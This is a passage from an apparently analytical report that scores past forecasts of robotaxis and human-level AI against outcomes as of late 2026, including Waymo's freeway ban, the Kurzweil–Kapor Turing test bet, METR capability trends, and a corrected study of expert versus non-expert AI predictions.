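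The safety record is good on city streets. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). These are the company's own comparisons, but the regulator's data at least point in the same direction. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291, although its cars drove 18% more miles. That is 6.0 collisions per million miles, which shouldn't be compared with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers, because California counts any contact, however minor.

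Waymo's cars have done much worse on freeways. The company began offering public freeway rides in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026, and told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen cases in which its cars had driven into closed roadworks. It resumed the rides at the end of July. On November 5, three of its cars entered another closed section, on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, one of its cars tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

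California's Department of Motor Vehicles responded by barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the Burlingame incident involved no collisions or injuries, but it also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Highways have fewer pedestrians and no left turns across traffic, and GM expected them to be the easy part, but a mistake at freeway speed can do much more damage.

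Waymo's American rivals are far behind. GM's taxi company, Cruise, suspended operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and GM closed the company in December 2024. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla calls its service Robotaxi, but in mid-2026 Brooks said all its cars had a human driver inside or in a vehicle following behind.

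China has driverless taxis on a similar scale. The technology company Baidu received permission in August 2022 to charge for rides without a safety driver in Wuhan and Chongqing, and reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also carry passengers without safety drivers in Chinese cities. These services show that more than one company can run driverless taxis, and that the taxis can work outside California's climate. Baidu's figure is self-reported and more than a year old, so it isn't enough to tell which country is ahead.

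### Three dates of arrival

Google showed in October 2015 that a car could drive itself, when it sent Steve Mahan, who is blind, for a ride through Austin, Texas, in a car with no steering wheel and nobody else on board. Public service began in October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless rides to everyone in part of the Phoenix area, but self-driving cars are not yet widely used.

The table gives the timing ratio for the three companies' forecasts of driverless cars, depending on which of these events the judge accepts. The last column covers both the sale of driverless cars to the public and their common use, since neither has happened.

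| Forecast | First ride alone, 2015 | Public taxi service, 2020 | On sale or in common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, 2008, for 2018 | 0.7 | 1.2 | More than 1.8 |
| Brin, 2012, for 2017 | 0.6 | 1.6 | More than 2.8 |
| Nissan, 2013, for 2020 | 0.3 | 1 | More than 1.8 |

Nissan had promised to sell driverless cars, so the driverless taxi service that another company opened in 2020 doesn't fulfil that promise, though a generous judge could count it as exactly on time. Brin said only that people would experience the technology, so it is fair to judge his forecast by the middle column.

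The accuracy of the Foresight Exchange's 15% forecast for 2015 depends just as much on what counts as the arrival of driverless cars. The traders get a poor Brier score of 0.72 if Mahan's ride counts, and an excellent 0.02 if a public service is required. The second reading seems closer to what most people would have meant by driverless cars in 2006.

### Does a car that asks for help count?

In all of these scores, a car counts as driverless if nobody inside it is driving or standing by to drive. Rodney Brooks thinks this definition is too generous. In January 2026 he wrote that "self driving" originally meant a car with no driver, either on board or remote, and that people mostly imagined it as a car their family would own. Waymo's cars can get help from staff in a control centre. The company also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

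A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how much the cars could depend on this help. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. They passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo said it had set up these checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed without confirmation.

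Brooks also describes meeting an empty Waymo on a steep street where a delivery truck was unloading a long pallet. The car tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks walked towards it to make it reverse. After a long pause, it turned around and left. Brooks inferred that somebody in the control centre had finally directed it, and argued that any human driver would have understood the situation immediately.

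In *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, the columnist Michael Hiltzik reports Waymo's response to this criticism. Mark Lewis, a Waymo spokesman, said the onboard software is always in control. When a situation is confusing, the car offers staff several possible paths, and they choose the best. They can't steer or brake, and Lewis said that "a human cannot tele-operate a Waymo vehicle".

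Waymo and Brooks mostly agree about what the staff do but disagree about whether it is driving. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to take the next left isn't driving the taxi. But deciding whether it is safe to cross a junction when the traffic lights are out is one of the harder parts of driving, even if somebody else presses the pedal. Waymo's description is accurate about control, but Brooks is right that people still make some of the judgements.

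Brooks wrote that the companies don't publish how often remote staff help their cars, but that people believed it was every few miles. The California data suggest it is much less often. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 for every 1,000 miles, about one every 200 miles. The count may leave out questions that staff answer while the car is still moving, so the figure Brooks reported could be closer to the truth if all help is counted.

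Hubbard also puts the rate at about four stops per 100 rides, with an average ride of 4.25 miles. Nearly half the miles had no passenger, so if the stops were spread evenly over all the miles, a passenger would experience one in about two of every 100 rides.

Those 161,824 stops come to about 73 an hour. If each took a staff member five minutes, six people on duty at any time could handle the average load for the whole state. That would cost far less than one driver per car, but the power cut showed that a company also has to plan for its worst day. Cleaning, charging and rescuing the cars takes additional people.

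Brooks's stricter definition hardly changes the date for capability, because cars now complete most trips without stopping for remote assistance. But it leaves no date for service, because every large service still has people standing by. Brin's forecast would then change from "late", with a ratio of 1.6, to "not yet", with a ratio of more than 2.8. That seems too harsh for a forecast about what passengers would experience. The stricter definition suits forecasts about replacing drivers' jobs or cutting the cost of a ride, because every control-centre worker affects both.

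GM's and Nissan's predictions failed under either definition, because nobody can buy the cars they described. The choice of definition doesn't affect the military target either, because Congress allowed full remote control. By mid-2026, Brooks had relaxed the definition for one of his own predictions and was willing to count services with remote help, as long as no safety driver sat in a front seat.

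Remote help is probably also part of the reason taxis came before family cars. A taxi company can keep its cars inside an area it has mapped, send someone to close a door, and stop the whole fleet when something goes wrong. A carmaker would have to provide the same support wherever owners took their cars. GM and Nissan made their forecasts about privately owned cars, which are harder to support, while Brin's wording could also apply to taxis.

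| Forecast | Forecaster type | Made | Date named | Outcome | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned (US Congress) | Government | 2000 | 2015 | Nearly all still have crews | Not yet | More than 1.7 |
| Driving resists automation because nobody can write down its rules (Levy and Murnane) | Outside critic | 2004 | None | Cars learned much of it from examples | Unscorable | None |
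| Driverless cars on the road (GM) | Company | 2008 | 2018 | Taxis from 2020, but no such car on sale | Not yet | More than 1.8 |
| Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars (Brin, Google) | Company | 2012 | 2017 | Driverless service open to the public in 2020 | Late (not yet, if remote help rules a car out) | 1.6 (more than 2.8) |
| Up to 75% of cars driverless (IEEE members) | Academic or engineer | 2012 | 2040 | A tiny share so far | Open | None |
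| Several models with autonomous driving (Nissan) | Company | 2013 | 2020 | Driver must still supervise | Not yet | More than 1.8 |
| 90% of miles automated (Musk, Tesla) | Company | 2013 | 2016 | Supervised city driving widely available in late 2022 | Late, read generously | About 3 |

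## How do the 2000s forecasts of human-level AI look now?

People who expected human-level AI by about 2020 were wrong. Most forecasters of the 2000s named later dates, typically between 2030 and 2085, so we can't judge their forecasts yet. But as of December 2026, AI has improved so much that dates around 2030 no longer seem implausible, at least for work that people do on a computer.

### Judging a date that hasn't come

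We can already score the forecasts whose dates have passed, but so far those are only the ones with the earliest dates. For the rest, we can take each forecaster's definition of human-level AI and check how much of it machines can already do.

Some surveys asked for the years by which people saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching a milestone. At the 2009 AGI conference (AGI-09), the median answers for a machine passing the Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. Someone with those views thought it 90% likely that no machine would pass by 2020, so the forecast wasn't wrong if none did. They should then have lowered the chance for 2040 only from 50% to 44% (the 40 percentage points between 2020 and 2040, divided by the 90 left after 2020). The lack of a pass by 2020 is therefore weak evidence about such a forecast, and what machines learned to do in the meantime is more informative.

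### What the surveys asked

Most figures in this table come from *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts. The split between Kruel's two groups comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

| Survey | People who answered | What they dated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 technology experts | The computing power and knowledge to build a machine equivalent to the human brain | 2085 |
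| AI@50, 2006 | 123 people at a conference | Computers that can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 readers of an AGI enthusiast's site | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | 2030 to 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 people at a conference on AI's effects | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
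| Kruel, 2011–12 | 37 AI and AGI researchers | AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2031 (AGI researchers), 2062 (other AI researchers) |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | AI that matches a typical person in most professions | 2040 to 2050 |

Two of these medians are less precise than the single years people quote for them. The median answer at AI@50 was "more than 50 years", so 2056 is the earliest date it could mean. Klein's median was a range ending in 2050.

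Bainbridge's question asked about a milestone that was in one way the easiest to reach, because the knowledge to build a machine could exist years before the machine does. The respondents still gave it the latest date. Few of the 26 worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*, and most came from government laboratories, universities and companies. They rated the brain-like machine's benefit to humanity at 5.6 out of 10.

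Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran the Winter Intelligence survey, and 41% of the people it approached replied. They were very unsure when human-level AI would arrive. Their median year was 2028 for a 10% chance and 2150 for a 90% chance.

Differences in wording explain only some of the spread. Alexander Kruel asked the researchers he interviewed by email much the same question, yet the median forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers were 31 years apart. The midpoint between the two medians is 2046, so the AGI researchers were closer if an AI that meets Kruel's description arrives before then.

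The longest estimate came from the economist Robin Hanson, who from about 2012 asked some ten AI experts how far their own subfield had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. About half said 5 to 10% of the way. At 10% every 20 years, reaching human level would take 200 years. That now looks far too long for mathematics and programming, because the estimate was based on steady progress.

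### What people said in public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, paid two researchers to collect public predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts then removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, which left 65 of the original 95. These are the medians for statements made since 2000:

| Group | People | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
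| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

With only six people in a group, adding one futurist could move the median by years. The sorting was also rough, since some people fit more than one group.

AI Impacts also had to turn vague statements into dates. It recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. For example, if a journalist asked whether there would be human-level AI in 2060 and the expert said yes, the entry would be 2060, even if the expert expected it in 2020. Some of these people therefore probably expected human-level AI sooner than the medians suggest.

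Public statements are also biased in the other direction, because people with something exciting to say are more likely to say it in public. AI Impacts compared the statements with surveys of similar people. Around half the surveys gave dates about a decade later, and the other half roughly agreed with the statements. Researchers separately dispute whether experts predicted any better than outsiders.

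### Forecasts with a name attached

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave one of the most precise early forecasts. In 2011 he told Kruel there was a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. 2028 is now about two years away.

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor who had worked in AI since the 1960s, thought "human-level" needed a practical test and suggested using employment. In answer to Kruel, he put the chance that machines could do about 80% of jobs at least as well as people at 10% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. This test is much harder to pass than Kruel's list of four technical fields, and easier to check than a phrase like "every aspect of intelligence".

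Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who helped run the AGI-09 poll, gave a talk in 2006 about reaching a positive singularity in ten years "if we really, really try". The world didn't make the kind of effort he had in mind, so the forecast can't be scored, but it looks very optimistic given how much money and computing power the field has needed since.

J. Storrs Hall, a former president of the Foresight Institute, claimed in 2011 that AI would replace scientists within a decade. It hadn't by 2021. In 2026 AI does a good deal of scientific work, but laboratories still employ scientists to choose the questions and check the answers. Ian Pearson predicted fully conscious robots with superhuman intelligence by 2020, but none had appeared by then. Robots still can't do the housework, so they lack superhuman intelligence, though nobody knows how to test whether they are conscious.

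Rodney Brooks, the best-known sceptic among roboticists, argued in a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum* that AI would develop step by step, not in a sudden singularity, but he gave no dates that could prove him wrong. In 2018 he predicted that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would not exist before 2048, and said he didn't expect to live to see one that understood people as well as a six-year-old does.

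In the 2006 Pew and Elon University survey, 54% of respondents said that autonomous technology such as robots and control systems would not move beyond human control by 2020, according to Elon University. They were right, and they deserve some credit because up to 46% didn't reject the scenario, though it bundled several claims together. Paul Saffo, the director of the Institute for the Future, feared that "sometime after 2020" machines would become intelligent and end up treating people as pets. He set no deadline, so his prediction can't be proven wrong.

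### The bet on 2029

Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor defined much more carefully what would count as success. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules of their bet. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the test by the end of 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. Kurzweil reached that date by extending trends in computing.

A committee with one member from each side and one neutral member picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge has a two-hour text chat with each of the four candidates (the three foils and the computer), which comes to eight hours per judge and 24 in all. A full session has at least three such trials. The candidates may make up their life stories. The foils can't have their intelligence enhanced by machines, including outside computers.

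The computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank at least equals that of two of the three foils.

The second condition is so strict that even a perfect imitator could fail a trial by bad luck. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would be as likely as any foil to land anywhere in the ranking, so it would come in the top two of four about half the time, or slightly more often because ties count in its favour. The rules leave open how many of the trials a machine has to pass.

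In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The Daily Dot explained that this didn't settle Kurzweil's bet, because the conversations lasted five minutes and the program only had to fool 30% of the judges. Kurzweil stood to gain if the result counted, but he was unimpressed and published a transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims.

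Newer programs are far better at passing for human. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was the human. People picked GPT-4.5 over the real human 73% of the time when the researchers told it to play a particular character, and 36% of the time without that instruction.

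If each judge in the bet independently had a 73% chance of mistaking the computer for a human, the chance that at least two of the three would do so is 3 × 0.73² − 2 × 0.73³, or about 82%. But the bet's judges would have two hours rather than five minutes, and they could spend that time on questions designed to expose a machine. The computer might also give itself away by translating Tibetan or solving a hard equation in seconds, so it would have to hide such abilities.

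Kurzweil still looks more likely than not to win the bet. Barnett (2020) posed it as a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. By October 2025, its 525 forecasters gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass in time.

If Kurzweil won his bet with Kapor, it would be weaker evidence of human-level AI than they expected in 2002. Their rules treat passing the Turing test as proof of human-level intelligence, but programs have since learned to chat like people well before they could do most people's jobs. Daily life mostly carried on as before when the popular version of the test "went whooshing by", as OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) puts it.

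### What AI does in late 2026

Machines have advanced furthest in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a program handles unfamiliar puzzles.

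Researchers often measure AI's ability in software by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new results using this measure on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best public models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

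AI companies have also begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, the company estimated how often its agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) finished the work that researchers handed to them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures:

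| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate and may have become better at picking ones that suit the agents, so the models may not have improved by this much. The success rate also depends on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for watching over training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

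Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means it completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this number, which is a reason for caution.

An outside estimate supports this. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the company's historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment, though, and readers can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found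 most informative.

### Why the early dates look good

The people at AGI-09 were too cautious about the milestones that machines have already reached. They typically expected a machine to pass a school exam for nine-year-olds in 2030, but GPT-4 was passing exams for lawyers by 2023. They expected research worthy of a Nobel Prize to take another 15 years after the school exam. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at about that level, and it came about three years after GPT-4.

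Early dates are most plausible under Kruel's definition, because it covers only science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI already matches or exceeds good professionals in much of mathematics and a lot of programming. The AGI researchers' median forecast of 2031 leaves more than four years for progress in the rest of these fields.

The METR trend gives a rough idea of what could happen in that time. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so going from week-long to year-long tasks takes between five and six doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would be finishing year-long tasks in about 20 months, by mid-2028. Legg gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by that year. It could happen sooner if AI also speeds up AI research. The weak point of this calculation is that the tasks behind the trend mostly have answers that a computer can check.

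### What is still missing

Plenty of valuable work has no answer that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added more open-ended tasks to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the METR study behind the new trend line. In one of them, models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at marking philosophical arguments. But METR rates the newer models' test designs as "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year ago.

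OpenAI's own researchers had similar complaints about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said the company's coding agent had helped with key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported in September that people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

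METR (2026) also evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, before its release. METR thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. If AI can't yet replace the researchers who build it, Hall's claim about scientists in general is still some way from coming true.

More of the old definitions of human-level AI require it to do ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of jobs, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the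 best model matched the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index came out. Newer models may do better, but the score would have to more than triple to cover most of the projects.

None of these tests includes physical work. Müller and Bostrom asked about most human professions and Nilsson about 80% of jobs, so nursing, plumbing and cooking all count, and robots are still far from being able to do them. Someone could accept everything in the previous section about early dates and still think Nilsson's forecast of 2050 was a good guess.

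The definitions in this table all date from 2006 to 2013, so nobody has changed them in response to later AI milestones, as sceptics are sometimes accused of doing.

| Definition | Median or 50% date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a school exam for nine-year-olds (AGI-09) | 2030 | Met by 2023 |
| Passes the Turing test (AGI-09) | 2040 | Met for five-minute chats |
| Does research worthy of a Nobel Prize (AGI-09) | 2045 | Arguably met in mathematics, with human guidance |
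| Roughly matches people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming (Kruel) | 2031 or 2062 | Largely met in mathematics, partly in the rest |
| Matches a typical person in most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | 2040 to 2050 | Not met |
| Does about 80% of jobs (Nilsson) | 2050 | Not met |
| Simulates every aspect of human intelligence (AI@50) | After 2056 | Not met |

The early dates look best if human-level AI only has to do intellectual work that people can check. If it must also do most jobs, dates around 2050 are still plausible, because many of those jobs need much better robots too. Bainbridge's date of 2085 looks late under almost any definition, though a machine that worked like a human brain could still take that long.

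### The scores

The AGI-09 poll didn't specify how long its Turing test should last, so the table counts a five-minute test toward that forecast but not toward the bet, which has its own rules.

| Forecast | Forecaster type | Made | Date named | Outcome | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer passes a strict Turing test (Kurzweil) | Futurist | 2002 | 2029 | Short tests passed, long test still ahead | Open | None |
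| No computer passes that test (Kapor) | Outside critic | 2002 | Not before 2030 | As above | Open | None |
| Machine equivalent to the human brain possible (Bainbridge median) | Mixed | 2005 | 2085 | Absent | Open | None |
| Conscious, superhuman robots (Pearson) | Futurist | 2006 or earlier | 2020 | Absent | Not yet | More than 1.4 |
| Singularity in ten years, with enough effort (Goertzel) | AGI researcher | 2006 | 2016 | Condition not met | Unscorable | None |
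| Autonomous technology stays under human control (54% in the Pew and Elon survey) | Mixed | 2006 | Through 2020 | It did | On time | None |
| AI passes a school exam for nine-year-olds (AGI-09 median) | AGI researcher | 2009 | 2030 | Met by 2023 | Early | 0.7 |
| AI passes the Turing test (AGI-09 median) | AGI researcher | 2009 | 2040 | Five-minute test passed in 2025 | Early, read generously | 0.5 |
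| AI replaces scientists (Hall) | Futurist | 2011 | 2021 | Scientists still direct and check the work | Not yet | More than 1.5 |
| Even chance of human-level AI (Legg) | AGI researcher | 2011 | 2028 | Partly met | Open | None |
| Even chance that AI can do 80% of jobs (Nilsson) | Academic or engineer | About 2011 | 2050 | Far from met | Open | None |
| AI as good as people in four technical fields (Kruel, AGI researchers) | AGI researcher | 2011–12 | 2031 | Partly met | Open | None |
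| The same (Kruel, other AI researchers) | Academic or engineer | 2011–12 | 2062 | Partly met | Open | None |

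## Which kinds of forecaster came closest?

No type of forecaster came closest on everything. Companies and AGI researchers scored best, but their scores are based on very few forecasts. Accuracy seems to have depended more on the subject of the forecast than on who made it.

### The count

The sections on robots, translation, cars and human-level AI list 39 forecasts. Nine are still open and five can't be scored, which leaves 25 with a result. Moravec's forecast about the robot cook and the Pew respondents' forecast about machines escaping human control were both that something would *not* happen, which is easier to get right. The other 23 were forecasts that something would arrive by a certain date, and six came true by that date.

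| Forecaster type | Forecasts | Early or on time | Late | Not yet | Open | Unscorable | Median timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | At least 1.7 |
| Government or industry body | 9 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | At least 1.4 |
| Academic or engineer | 6 | 1 (Moravec) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | None |
| Futurist | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 1.4 |
| AGI researcher | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
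| Outside critic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Mixed survey | 2 | 1 (Pew) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | None |

The 23 forecasts of an arrival are an even smaller sample than they look, because they come from only 17 sources, six of which supplied two each. South Korea's plan appears twice only because reports disagreed about its date, and both of the AGI researchers' successes come from the same poll of 21 people.

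Three of the six successes also depend on a generous reading of the forecast. Louvat's robots in every home turned out to be vacuum cleaners, Pohle's speech translator was an experimental phone app, and the AGI researchers' Turing test lasted five minutes. On a strict reading, the only successes are Och's forecast about speech translation, DARPA's first-year target and the AGI researchers' forecast about the school exam. Companies, governments and AGI researchers would then have one success each.

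The AGI researchers' ratio of 0.6 also looks better than it is, because an early arrival counts as a success. Their forecasts were median dates, so the typical respondent thought the machine was as likely to come later as sooner. Arriving early is therefore as much an error as arriving late, and a ratio of 0.5 is as far off as a ratio of 2. The researchers were wrong by about as much as the robot industry's statisticians, but in the opposite direction.

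Almost none of the forecasts by academics and engineers can be checked, because most were for dates still decades away or had no usable date. For example, in 2005 *New tech speaks many languages at once* (Kanellos) covered a demonstration by Alex Waibel, a professor who built speech translators. The article opens by saying that "in a few years" you might be able to speak three languages at once. It's unclear whether Waibel or the reporter chose that date, and the word "might" means the forecast can't be proved wrong.

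### Comparing like with like

The types of forecaster also predicted different things, so their totals aren't directly comparable. Companies succeeded with three of their four forecasts about robots and translation but none of their four about cars. With no forecasts from carmakers and more from translation firms, companies would look much more accurate.

UNECE and the IFR came closer on household robots than the South Korean government did. Based on subtraction from their published totals, makers sold about 71% of the domestic robots and 76% of the entertainment robots that they had forecast for 2005 to 2008. Because the two shortfalls were similar, the forecasters seem to have overestimated growth in general rather than misjudged one product.

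On translation, Och's forecast and DARPA's first-year target were the most accurate, and both were made by people running the projects they were forecasting. But inside knowledge didn't guarantee accuracy. GM's and Nissan's forecasts of their own work were less accurate, and so was DARPA's final target, which came from the same programme as its first.

AGI researchers were scored only on human-level AI, where they did better than Pearson and Hall, the two futurists whose predicted dates have passed. But the researchers' successful predictions were about an exam and a conversation. Pearson predicted conscious superhuman robots and Hall predicted the replacement of scientists, which are both much harder to achieve.

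That difference appears across all 23 forecasts. The next table groups them by whether they were about a capability, a product or adoption, and shows how many in each group came true in time.

| Forecaster type | Capability | Product | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |
| Government or industry body | 1 of 2 | None made | 0 of 7 |
| Futurist | 0 of 1 | None made | 0 of 3 |
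| AGI researcher | 2 of 2 | None made | None made |
| All | 4 of 6 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 12 |

Louvat's is the only adoption forecast counted as a success, and on a strict reading nobody forecast adoption correctly. Governments and industry bodies score badly largely because they mostly forecast adoption, which is what they care about. AGI researchers did well partly because they only had to predict what a machine would be able to do. IBM's forecast of speech translation shows the same effect, since it was much more accurate about the product than about its adoption.

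The table has too few forecasts in each cell to separate the effect of the forecaster from the effect of the question. Researchers tried to find out whether experts forecast differently from everyone else by using a much larger collection of forecasts about human-level AI.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the public predictions that MIRI had paid two researchers to collect. Of the 257 entries, which went back to the 1950s, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

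Few people had given a single date, so Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. For a group of experts, he took the median expert's year. Some people had predicted AI slightly below human level or far above it. He used their dates unchanged because there were roughly as many of each.

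Predicted dates for human-level AI often differed by 50 years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 (34%) placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 33 labelled as non-expert, 13 (39%) did. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise helped, and that current predictions might well suffer from the same biases as the failed ones.

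They proposed an explanation based on psychological research, which has found that experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone predicting human-level AI is forecasting a machine that has never existed and may wait a whole career to find out. If they are right, we should also expect better forecasts from a programme such as DARPA's, where an editor counted the mistakes every year.

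The theory is plausible, but the numbers were weak evidence for it even before anyone found a mistake in them. With groups of 62 and 33, chance alone would often produce a gap of ten percentage points, so a real difference of that size could easily have gone unnoticed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) also points out that the two groups may have named similar dates because laypeople got theirs from experts.

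Earlier failed predictions don't show that the latest one is wrong. If people in every decade say "about 20 years", they will be wrong in every decade until the last one. Somebody who said it in 2010 was naming 2030, which no longer looks silly. Repeating the same estimate does suggest that people weren't responding much to evidence.

### The wrong column

Four years later, Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that the comparison of experts with non-experts hadn't compared the two groups. She had noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert.

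It did have columns recording how each person had arrived at a prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Of the entries, 62 had a mark under "expert authority" and 33 did not, the same numbers as in the study. Sotala agreed that this was probably the column they had used.

"Expert authority" seems to have meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. AI researchers who gave no reasons got this mark, as did journalists who relied on what researchers said. AI researchers who supported a date with a model or an argument did not, so they were counted as "non-experts".

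As a result, some people were in both groups. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared at least once as an expert and once as a non-expert. So did I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote early on about superintelligent machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. This overlap would make the two groups look more alike, but the repeats made up only a little over 10% of the data. Other entries were in the wrong group. Ben Goertzel, for example, was counted as a non-expert even though he has spent his career on AGI.

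Grace found only about ten obviously misplaced entries out of 95, but another 30 were doubtful for other reasons. The study had actually found that predictions based only on expert judgement look much like the rest. Kurzweil, for instance, gave about the same date whether or not he mentioned the growth of computing power.

Armstrong accepted the correction and made a new comparison, using AI Impacts' edited version of the data and the four groups it had sorted people into.

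| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups' predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers and futurists tended to predict human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, while half of the "others" put it more than 75 years away. Armstrong still saw a general tendency to choose 10 to 25 years in every group except the "others".

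He called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of only 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, which also reproduce the totals in the last row. If those are the group sizes, the AGI researchers' 54% is seven predictions and the others' 13% is one. Even if the two groups of researchers had the same forecasting habits, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 54% and 27%, in the same direction, about one time in nine.

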